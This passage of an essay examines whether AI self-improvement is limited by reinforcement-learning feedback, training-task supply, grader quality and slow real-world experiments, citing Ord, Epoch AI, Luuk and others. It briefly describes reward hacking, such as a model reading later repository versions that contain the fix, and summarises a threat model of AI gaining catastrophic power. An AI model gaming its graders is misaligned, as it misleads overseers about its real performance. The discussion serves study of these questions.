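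If all 64 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The same is true if they all succeed. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training tasks for an article published by Epoch AI, report that task builders therefore pay close attention to the success rate. Information theory gives the value of tasks between these extremes. If the model succeeds with probability p, the outcome of one attempt carries at most

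H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. An outcome that is nearly certain in advance tells the model almost nothing.

| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 6% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, because the model may learn to solve the first group after some training. Once the success rate on a task reaches about 70 per cent, a lab might drop it for harder ones. Another interviewee wanted a "smooth gradient" of difficulty, and a third wanted tasks that draw on common skills. A set of tasks that met all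 these requirements would be close to a training sequence.

The formula is symmetrical, so very reliable models also learn slowly. At a success rate of 99 per cent, an attempt again provides only 0.08 bits. Removing the last few errors therefore takes many attempts, which matters for long research projects in which one mistake can ruin the result.

### How little a long attempt returns

Ord compares this yield with that of pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from a token of text, because that is roughly what it takes to pick one token out of about 100,000. Once the model can predict text fairly well, it learns perhaps 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a single grade, which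 comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord thinks a million tokens per attempt is a reasonable guess for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. He estimates that switching to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

When only the final result is graded, longer tasks give a model less feedback for each hour of work. A model that manages a month-long project and gets a pass-or-fail verdict at the end receives at most one bit of information for a month of simulated work. A self-improvement loop that depends on AI systems learning to run long research projects would therefore have especially little feedback to learn from.

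Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. Graders can raise the limit by giving partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. A bit about success at a task is also usually worth more than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Reinforcement learning has worked very well despite these numbers. Ord's explanation is that it makes AI very good at the tasks it trains on without improving its skills more broadly. DeepMind's programs for Atari games and Go soon became far better than people, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining on text, by contrast, improved thousands of skills that nobody had specifically aimed to improve. Ord expects fewer of these unplanned gains as labs rely more on reinforcement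 learning. If he is right, the self-improvement loop might still run, since labs can train directly on AI research, but the benefits to other fields would arrive later.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a different explanation. Its author had accepted reasoning like Ord's but could not reconcile it with the results. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and large gains sometimes appear after ten. The author also says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of attempts. Imitation gives a signal on every token, so it should work much better if the number of bits were decisive.

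The proposed answer is that pretraining supplies a lot of information, but little of it concerns the task. Most tokens in an attempt have little to do with whether it succeeds, so learning to predict them outweighs learning from the few that matter. A grade carries very little information, but all of it concerns the task. A small calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a model already knows the right approach to a kind of problem but uses it only once in a thousand attempts. Picking out one option in a thousand takes about ten bits, so in principle a modest number of informative grades could teach the model to use that approach every time.

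The essay calls itself speculative and gives no measurements for the comparison with imitation. It also accepts much of Ord's argument. On this account, reinforcement learning works only when the model can already almost do the task. It could not teach a model a language from scratch, because that would take far too many bits. Labs therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want, until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to start.

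Mid-training brings back the need for data. According to the essay, language models hardly have to explore now, because human writing already contains most of the approaches they need. For new tasks, labs mostly try to collect human examples of the work itself, or enough examples of people exploring for the model to learn how to explore. If frontier research requires approaches that appear in neither kind of example, models will be slow to find them from grades alone.

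Compute may also limit reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Labs could afford the early increases because they started from a very low base, but Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon. Most of the remaining gains would then come from letting models reason for longer, which labs would have to pay for every time they used the models.

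Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the evidence for this estimate, which comes mainly from a pair of charts showing how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored on a mathematics test. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The charts have only a few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. Ord's checks against later models gave broadly consistent results, but there is still little evidence.

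Better training methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which one method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common alternative. If the slope in OpenAI's chart doubled, reinforcement learning would need about 100 times more compute, instead of 10,000 times more, to match the gain from inference. The experiment used much less compute than o1 did, so it shows that the slope can change but not that it has changed at the frontier. AI researchers, human or artificial, would be working to find such methods.

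Running costs also matter to the loop because they determine how many AI researchers a lab can afford to run. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27 per cent took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. If costs keep falling at anything like this rate, expensive reasoning is more likely to delay the first AI researchers by a year or two than to rule them out.

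### How labs get their tasks

A training task consists of a prompt and a grader. It runs inside an environment, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, which determines what the model can do and what happens as a result. In an example from Barber and Denain, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates on an imitation of Airbnb. An environment like this can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one.

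Interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Prices for environments vary more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good imitation of a complicated product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

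These prices seem less extreme compared with the cost of using the tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, cost $480. If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells training tasks and benefits if labs buy expensive ones, but the arithmetic is sound for attempts of that length. If a lab saves $1,000 by buying a cheaper task that teaches nothing, it wastes more on compute over those five runs than it saved.

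Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks. They compare that spending with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. So a leading lab could buy several times as many tasks before they became its main expense, and revenue from better models would help pay for them.

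Good tasks are harder to buy. People in the business told Barber and Denain that the main difficulty was managing a growing number of experts and checking their work, rather than finding them. One start-up founder said this was the only thing keeping the company from earning more. Contractors need motivation as well as pay, and their employers have to make sure they aren't getting a language model to write the tasks. A lab can't solve these problems quickly by spending more, because managers and inspectors also take time to find and train. As long as people make most of the tasks, the difficulty of organising them will limit how fast the supply can grow.

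Much of the work of making training tasks comes from faulty graders. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a high score, including cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In one example from the interviews, the model looks at later versions of the code repository, which already contain the fix. Interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a task, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Cheating remained the interviewees' main concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

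A small flaw in a grader does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a model finds a way to cheat in 1 per cent of its attempts. If it solves the task properly half the time, about 2 per cent of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If it solves the task properly only 1 per cent of the time, half of them are. A self-improving system has to learn from tasks at the edge of its abilities, so the grader has to be most reliable on those tasks.

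Some work can't be graded as a simple pass or fail. Many repairs to a program may pass the same tests, for example, but some leave it much easier to maintain than others. When a reliable grader is hard to build but good examples are easy to produce, labs can train by imitation instead, which needs only one good attempt. Barber and Denain report some growth in this kind of training. Imitation is less useful for surpassing the people or models that produced the examples.

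As a model improves, it solves more of its training tasks almost every time and stops learning from them, even if they are good tasks. If self-improvement doubled the pace of progress, it would use up tasks about twice as fast. People could hardly make tasks fast enough to keep up for many doublings, so how much this bottleneck slows progress depends on whether AI systems can make the tasks themselves.

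### Systems that set their own tasks

A language model can write thousands of tasks in an afternoon, but it may not know the answers, or may get them wrong. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a large number of useless environments exist because many developers have an AI produce a buggy copy of a website.

One solution is to start with a known answer and build the task backwards from it, so the task maker doesn't have to be able to solve the task. For example, a model can take a program that passes its tests, delete one of its functions and ask for a replacement, which the existing tests will grade. It can also quickly multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the product, which are hard to find.

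*Absolute Zero* (2025) turns this into a complete training method that starts with a pretrained model and uses no outside training problems. The model alternates between proposing tasks and solving them. To propose a task, it looks at several earlier examples and writes a new program and an input. A computer runs the program and records the output. It rejects programs that contain errors, do something unsafe, or could give different outputs on different runs, which would make the recorded answer unreliable.

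Each stored program can provide three kinds of task:

- In a deduction task, the model gets the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it.
- In an induction task, it gets examples of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program.

Running the code checks the answers to all three kinds of task. Deduction and abduction tasks can therefore be graded even if the model couldn't have solved them when it wrote them. The method avoids the objection that a model can't learn from its own text, because the results come from outside the model.

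However, correct grades don't guarantee useful tasks. A proposer rewarded when the solver fails would write impossible tasks, for example by scrambling the input beyond recovery. One rewarded for tasks that the solver always gets right would write trivial ones. Giving the highest reward to tasks that the solver gets right about half the time avoids both problems. But the proposer could still fill the training set with list-shuffling puzzles of the right difficulty, because H(p) measures only how uncertain the outcome is, not whether the skill is worth having.

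Board games avoid this difficulty. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games and gets close to one bit of information from each. The opponent improves at the same rate as the program, so the training gets harder automatically. The tasks also can't drift away from the goal, because the goal is to win the game. Self-play took programs far beyond the best human Go players, but Ord notes that a superhuman Go program from DeepMind couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child.

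Some critics think this approach must level off soon after it passes human ability, because people write the graders, and a system that gets full marks on everything people can think of has nothing left to learn from. One reply is that engineers already deal with this by adding harder problems, so an AI that can do their job can do the same. Mathematicians also set themselves problems that nobody assigned. This reply works if the AI can also judge which new problems are worth solving. In fields where only real-world experience can show this, writing harder problems won't be enough.

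AI research is fairly well suited to training tasks because some of its goals come with a score. Barber and Denain mention environments based on nanoGPT speedrunning, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The grader measures the time and checks the loss, and scores can keep improving until training can't get any faster. But every attempt includes a training run, so grading 64 attempts per task uses up experimental compute, and a shortage of chips can limit how many attempts are graded. Training small models takes less compute but may reveal little about what works in large ones.

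### Sharpening old skills or learning new ones

Even with unlimited tasks, reinforcement learning might only make a model more consistent at things it can already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and varied the number of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but when given many, the original models caught up and often solved more of the problems at least once.

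A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. It will solve about 5 of them with one attempt each, but almost certainly all 100 with 256 attempts each. Training might raise the success rate to 90 per cent on 80 of the problems and reduce it to zero on the other 20. The trained model will then solve about 72 with one attempt each, but never more than 80 with any number of attempts, because it has lost some of the variety that occasionally led to unusual solutions.

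If that were all reinforcement learning could do, it would be a weak basis for an intelligence explosion, because the gains would end once training had brought out everything the model learned in pretraining.

One reply is that training can let a model complete long tasks that it effectively could not do before, by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose that a task has 20 steps and that the original model gets each right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99 per cent, the model completes the task 82 per cent of the time. A sceptic can correctly answer that a task with a step the model never gets right will remain impossible, but a model might accomplish a great deal before it reached that limit.

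Training directly on the 20-step task would fail, because the model would almost never succeed and the grader would have nothing to reward. On 5-step tasks, the model succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, just above the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for. If practice on these tasks raises its success rate per step to 80 per cent, it will solve 10-step tasks 11 per cent of the time, and the lab can move on to those. Sharpening existing skills in the right order can therefore lead to new ones. Labs can also add successful attempts to the mid-training data for the next model.

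There is also direct evidence that training extends what models can do. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning has let models perform tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute, including many of the software tasks in METR's evaluations. It did this largely by helping them make productive use of longer chains of reasoning and more tool calls, as the 20-step example would suggest. In an older case, DeepMind's AlphaGo, whose training included a large amount of self-play, played a move that surprised professional Go players in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

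Yue and colleagues' result is best read as describing what happens when a lab trains a model for a limited time on problems the original model can sometimes solve. It is much weaker evidence about training on a long series of increasingly difficult tasks. Their finding that training makes a model's answers less varied may be the more lasting worry, because research depends on occasionally trying something unusual. A lab can keep more variety by accepting a less reliable model, but nobody knows the best balance for a system that does AI research.

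### Mathematics in 2026

Formal mathematics comes closest to having unlimited reliable graders. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It needs no human judge, and it rejects wrong arguments even when they are persuasive. If a shortage of graders holds AI back elsewhere, progress should be unusually fast in formal mathematics.

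Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. OpenAI's system produced a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Another run generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs in Lean. AI systems also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain computational problems are, and a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

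Some of these results are better supported than others. Genewein and colleagues cite only the AI companies and their models for the Navier–Stokes proof, the manuscripts and the candidate refutations, and mention no outside verification. The results without a formal proof are weak evidence of what AI can do until other mathematicians have checked them.

A Lean proof removes most of this doubt. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement expresses the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. A slip in one definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one, so someone has to read the statement and its definitions, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof. Without a formal proof, experts have to check the whole argument, and a system that writes hundreds of manuscripts at once can produce them much faster than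 referees can read them.

In mathematics, too, the bottleneck can move. Once correct proofs are easy to produce, the scarce skill is choosing theorems worth proving, which Lean cannot score. An AI system can state endless theorems of suitable difficulty that interest nobody. The market for training tasks may already reflect a related problem. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said such tasks are easy to create but improve other abilities less than tasks from other fields do.

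## Knowledge that has to come from the outside world

A program can check a proof without outside information. But calculation alone can't show whether a new drug damages the liver or whether customers will pay for a new product, so someone has to test the drug or offer the product for sale and wait for the result. If AI systems need this kind of knowledge to build better AI systems, the self-improvement loop can't go faster than the experiments.

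### What a system can improve without new data

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), Sebastian Benthall of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a system can't set off an intelligence explosion just by rewriting itself. He starts from a formula that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = effort / resistance

If an AI system works on improving itself, the effort it puts in grows with its intelligence. If improvements stay equally hard to make, its intelligence then grows exponentially, which Benthall counts as an explosion. But improvements may get harder in proportion to the system's intelligence, because it makes the easy ones first. The added difficulty then roughly offsets the added effort, and the system's intelligence grows by about the same amount each year.

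To see how resistance behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, since becoming more intelligent in any field includes making better predictions about it. He models an ideal predictor with Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

This gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of data D. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | H) is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data. A system could improve its predictions in four ways:

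- It can calculate more accurately, until the result is exact.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from a better prior, but without data it has no grounds for choosing one.
- It can get more informative data. This has no fixed limit, but the system has to interact with whatever it wants to predict.

Benthall concludes that a self-improving system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that its surroundings determine how quickly it can get them. He doesn't consider the argument decisive.

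The first two limits exist, but the argument doesn't show how far away they are, and later efficiency gains show that they were still far off in 2019. The point about priors is also less restrictive than it looks, because a neural network's design works rather like a prior, making some patterns easier to learn than others, and researchers can improve it by training networks and comparing the results. Benthall would count those results as data, but a lab can produce them on its own chips, without waiting for a clinical trial or a customer. His argument that self-improvement needs data is therefore much stronger than his argument that the data must come from outside the lab.

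### How much intelligence can speed up research

Hendrik Luuk, of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, makes a more detailed argument about experiments in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk defines knowledge as claims that have passed an experimental test, and intelligence as skill at choosing which claims to test. One system is therefore more intelligent than another if more of the claims it proposes pass when both have the same knowledge and compute.

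Luuk's main example is Archimedes, whom he considers as brilliant as Gauss or Einstein. Archimedes still could not have discovered relativity, because he had no algebraic notation, no calculus, no long record of planetary observations and no experiments on the speed of light. Luuk expects a superintelligent AI to be in the same position regarding whatever people haven't yet discovered.

He then sets out conditions that would together be sufficient for what he calls fast catastrophic supremacy, in which an AI system gains world-shaping power and misuses it within minutes to a couple of weeks:

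1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or can acquire it quickly.
3. It can quickly turn this knowledge into control, for example over machines or institutions.
4. The knowledge and control together make it capable of causing a catastrophe.
5. It soon uses this capability to do so.

Luuk's argument about experiments is aimed at the second condition. If the missing knowledge requires physical tests, acquiring it will take months or years. But the first condition already assumes superintelligence, so the argument mostly concerns what happens after an intelligence explosion. It applies to the explosion itself only if AI research also has to wait for slow tests.

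To estimate how much intelligence could help, Luuk uses a simple model of research. A system chooses one hypothesis at a time and tests it. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the available hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that the next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk represents an ordinary researcher by a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one by 0.9. If one hypothesis in twenty is productive, the model gives these results:

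| | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a test succeeds | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Average number of tests for ten successes | 69 | 11 |
| Time if each test takes 100 days | 19 years | 3 years |
| Time if each test takes an hour | 69 hours | 11 hours |

The superintelligent researcher is about 6.2 times faster. If productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9. In Luuk's simulations of a whole research programme, where some hypotheses became testable only after others had succeeded, the superintelligent system finished 8.9 times faster than the ordinary one when tests were slow. Making tests a hundred times faster left the advantage almost unchanged, at 8.6 times, but cut the superintelligent system's finishing time from 979 units to about 10.

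The ninefold limit depends on the chosen values of β, but even a system that chooses perfectly has to wait for its tests. Since β can't exceed 1, no system can be more than ten times as fast as a researcher with a β of 0.1. For a researcher with a β of 0.001, the limit would be 1,000 times. In Luuk's simulation, the superintelligent system was up to 82 times faster than one that chose almost entirely at random. He did not measure β in real scientists, and he presents the simulation as an illustration of his theory, not as a model of actual AI systems.

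Luuk thinks this creates a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. If most hypotheses are productive, anyone can find them, and superintelligence adds little. In his easiest scenario, superintelligence was only 1.8 times faster. If productive hypotheses are rare, superintelligence helps a lot, but in physical research each necessary test still takes a long time. This delay disappears when tests are quick, as Luuk accepts for purely digital work. Most AI research is digital, although a large training run can be slow and expensive.

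### Ways to shorten the wait

One way is to run many experiments at once. Luuk replies that this produces more results per month but doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner, and that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He calculates the minimum time for a research programme by multiplying the number of necessary successes by the length of a test, which assumes that tests run one at a time. As with skills that build on one another, the longest chain of dependent tests sets the minimum. Ten tests of 100 days each take 1,000 days in sequence, but 300 days if they can be done in three stages, with all the tests in a stage running at the same time.

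Better experimental design can reduce the number of tests by a factor that grows with the number of candidates, although Luuk argues that more informative experiments would reduce it only by a constant factor. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds has some desired effect and that a test takes a week. Testing the compounds one by one takes 512 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. A chemist can instead give each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, the first containing every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that show the effect reveal the right compound's number, and since all ten tests can run at the same time, the answer arrives after one week. This works only if the compounds don't interfere with each other.

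A more intelligent designer might also choose problems that require fewer tests. In an interview with Understanding AI, Bostrom said that a design may depend on precise measurements of physical quantities, but a smarter system could look for another that works whatever the exact values are, as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. The article argues that this probably wouldn't save much time. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament, and the article expects advanced nanotechnology to take years of trial and error on expensive machines. Bostrom's idea is sensible where robust designs exist, and engineers already look for them, but nobody can know in advance how many problems have such a solution.

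Simulation can replace experiments when researchers know the relevant laws well enough and have the compute to apply them. For example, engineers can test a simulated bridge to failure a thousand times in an afternoon. But a simulation based on an incomplete account of how the liver works will have the same gaps as that account, and drug trials are needed to find them. AI research largely avoids this problem because most of its experiments already run on computers.

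Researchers can also make the tests themselves faster. Luuk's model assumes a fixed test time, which he calls its strongest assumption. He notes that a new instrument or a quicker substitute test also needs validation, but agrees that later experiments could then become much faster. Faster tests could be the most important improvement for a self-improving system, since they would shorten every later round of research.

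The remaining delays vary widely. In drug development, according to Luuk, making a compound takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, clinical trials take years, and observing long-term effects can take decades. Choosing better compounds would avoid many failed trials, but researchers would still need ten years to see what a drug does over ten years, unless they already had a reliable early sign of the later effect.

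Ord shows that AI capabilities could go to infinity in finite time only if the time taken by each round of self-improvement approached zero. That could not happen if every round included an experiment with a fixed minimum length. Progress could still be extremely fast, though, if each round brought very large gains.

### Learning from use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to whole industries in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, quotes the essay at length in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

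Their main example is the self-driving car. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions, which provides better data for improving the next car. AlphaZero improved through a similar cycle by playing board games against itself, but it took a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, because developers could expand each round of road testing only so far beyond the last. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, also attributes it to developers needing field trials to collect data for the next version.

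Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is hard. Discoveries in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people or organisations, and they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan writes that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. The first claim is too strong, since labs are still finding ways to get more out of existing text, but a system can't learn from the internet what nobody has written there.

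The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the task doesn't require decades of data. Self-driving cars needed that much because their software learned inefficiently, and the group sees no reason why AI should remain less data-efficient than people or stop at human efficiency. Teenagers have a head start because they have spent more than a decade learning how objects and other people move, but AI systems can have one too if they learn those things elsewhere.

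Learning to drive and proving that a car is safe require different amounts of data. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. The developer then needs about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars that each cover 100 miles a day would take about eight years. A hundred thousand cars would take a month, but the regulator would have to allow them all on the road before they were shown to be safe. A car that learned to drive from much less data would still need these test miles, unless people accepted another kind of evidence.

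Luuk's simulations also included approval delays, which made ten important steps take twenty times as long as usual. In the digital scenario, the delays raised the superintelligent system's total time from about 10 units to 52, and the ordinary system's from 90 to 146. The superintelligent system's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, because a system that does everything else faster spends a larger share of its time waiting for approval.

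Public use of AI models can supply some of the missing knowledge. The AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how data-efficient a model would have to be to learn social science from them. But a conversation about a new policy doesn't show what would have happened without it. To separate cause from coincidence, researchers often have to change something for one group and compare the result with a group for which they changed nothing. A company with hundreds of millions of users could quickly run some experiments of this kind, such as testing which explanation helps people solve a problem, but it couldn't run others, such as varying tax rates.

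Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a weaker reason to expect a delay in the self-improvement loop than it may seem. They write that it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because both benefits and risks come mainly from using AI. A guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems. Better algorithms alone would not remove them. The AI Futures Project agrees that factories and robots will present more obstacles, but its forecast starts inside the labs, where people know how to use AI and face little regulation. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen in the labs while hospitals and car factories change much more slowly.

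The two sides disagree more about what will happen to obstacles outside the labs. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help overcome these too, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep control of them. Their forecast is therefore partly a policy proposal. Even if they are right about how long experiments take, it could prove wrong because governments choose other policies.

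### Narrow and broad capabilities

A shortage of data about the outside world could hold back the broad capabilities that matter for the economy without slowing the narrow ones that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for the research loop to accelerate is that the direct effect of past discoveries and the effect through narrow capabilities add up to more than 1. Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate includes a third term, which measures how the link from algorithmic efficiency to broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. This term is negative if better algorithms help less and less because the data is missing.

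Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.1 and the third is −0.2. The research loop accelerates, because 1.1 is above 1, but progress in broad capabilities slows, because the total of all three terms is only 0.9. By the time algorithms are ten times as efficient, they are improving 26 per cent faster than at the start, while broad capabilities are improving 21 per cent more slowly. Outsiders who judge progress by its effect on the economy might think AI progress is slowing down.

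Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and results are easy to check in much of mathematics and programming and in parts of AI research. They imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

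The division also exists within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect, from first principles, that AI will help more with making models cheaper to run, which is easy to check, than with designing new architectures, which is expensive to check. If large gains eventually require a new architecture, or some other major breakthrough that benchmarks don't reward, the narrow loop could run fast for a while and then slow down. Whether the loop can do without broader skills therefore depends on how far AI can get through improvements that are easy to measure.

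A narrow system could also find something that makes broad skills much easier to acquire. Cunningham and colleagues mention one possibility, an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating a model's weights while people use it. A long period in which AI improved mainly at AI research could then end in rapid progress elsewhere. A forecaster who extended the slow trend in broad capabilities would not predict that progress.

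### From graded tasks to ordinary work

The narrow loop's reach depends partly on whether training on tasks with a reliable grader also improves performance on tasks without one. A model that learns to test its programs might become more careful in general, or it might learn only what helps a program pass its tests. The start-up founder's finding that training on mathematics tasks carries over less than training on other tasks slightly supports the second possibility.

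A good test score can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an older tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It was a specialised prediction tool, not a language model, so it is weak evidence about how reinforcement learning affects today's models. But the problem is general, because a score measures performance only on cases like those in the test.

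The AI Futures Project responds by citing a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One of the group's members, who is a doctor, finds the figure believable. Many of these doctors ask the model to look for problems in a treatment plan, a task that has no simple score. This is decent evidence that a general model can be useful in a field it wasn't built for. It doesn't show how often the advice was right, or whether the usefulness came from training on graded tasks rather than from the large amount of medical text in pretraining.

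Economic data so far, however, suggests that skill at graded tasks may not carry over easily to ordinary work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three. But the survey also covers years with much weaker models, and it can't show whether AI lacked the skill or firms were slow to adopt it or used it badly.

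A lab could test the question more directly by taking two copies of a pretrained model, training one on mathematics and programming tasks with automatic graders, and giving both the same basic training in following instructions. Experts who didn't know which model was which could then compare the two models' plans for, say, reorganising a hospital department. Tracking the results of plans that hospitals adopted would be a better test, but much slower. That delay is one reason labs know more about how their models do on graded tasks than at ordinary work.

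### Learning on the job

A new employee usually learns many things that aren't in any manual, such as which customer complaints are serious or which machine needs gentle handling. Such knowledge is called tacit when the people who have it can't easily put it into words. *Understanding AI* compares people who expect superintelligence to master everything with the advocates of central planning whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised in 1945. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among millions of people, and that no central planner could gather it all. Much of it is still in people's heads or in private databases that their owners have reasons not to share. Knowledge of one field is also a poor substitute for knowledge of another, so knowing all about French literature doesn't make a model better at designing rockets.

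A model with frozen weights can read notes about its earlier work, but practice doesn't change its weights, so it starts each assignment with the same underlying skills. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's name, but less well for a skill that takes a person months of practice, because someone would have to put the skill into words first. If AI systems can't learn on the job, they may do many separate tasks well and still fail to replace an experienced worker. Their developers would have to collect data for each job in advance, which would delay broad capabilities.

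The AI Futures Project would treat this as another problem of data efficiency, which AI research can improve. Understanding AI partly agrees. It compares today's models to students who must read thousands of documents on a topic before they start to understand it, and it expects future models to learn much more from each document. But it still expects progress to slow at the frontier of human knowledge, where models would have to make discoveries instead of reading about them.

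If developers found a way for models to learn on the job, the effects could be sudden, because copies of a model can share what they learn and people largely can't. Suppose 100,000 copies each spend a day at a different workplace, and the developer combines everything they learned into one model. That model would gain 400 working years of experience in a day. But customers might not let the developer reuse what a copy learned about their business, and copies that did similar work would learn many of the same things. A decision that takes six months to succeed or fail would still take six months, although the developer could follow 100,000 such decisions at once.

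The self-improvement loop needs less knowledge from the outside world than the rest of the economy does. A lab that uses an AI system for research can record every experiment, failed idea and comment from a colleague. Even if the model can't update its weights as it works, the lab can train the next model on those records, so the models learn once per generation instead of every day. Some tacit knowledge will be missing, such as a senior researcher's unexplained sense that an approach won't work. But the lab can check many such judgements by running the experiment, if it has chips to spare.

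Making more chips, by contrast, requires factories, complicated machines and experienced workers, and much of what those workers know belongs to other companies. If AI can keep improving AI on the chips a lab already has, the lab can put off learning about manufacturing. But if better algorithms keep needing more compute, AI progress will depend on tacit knowledge and slow physical tests.

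## How strong the loop is in 2026, as measured

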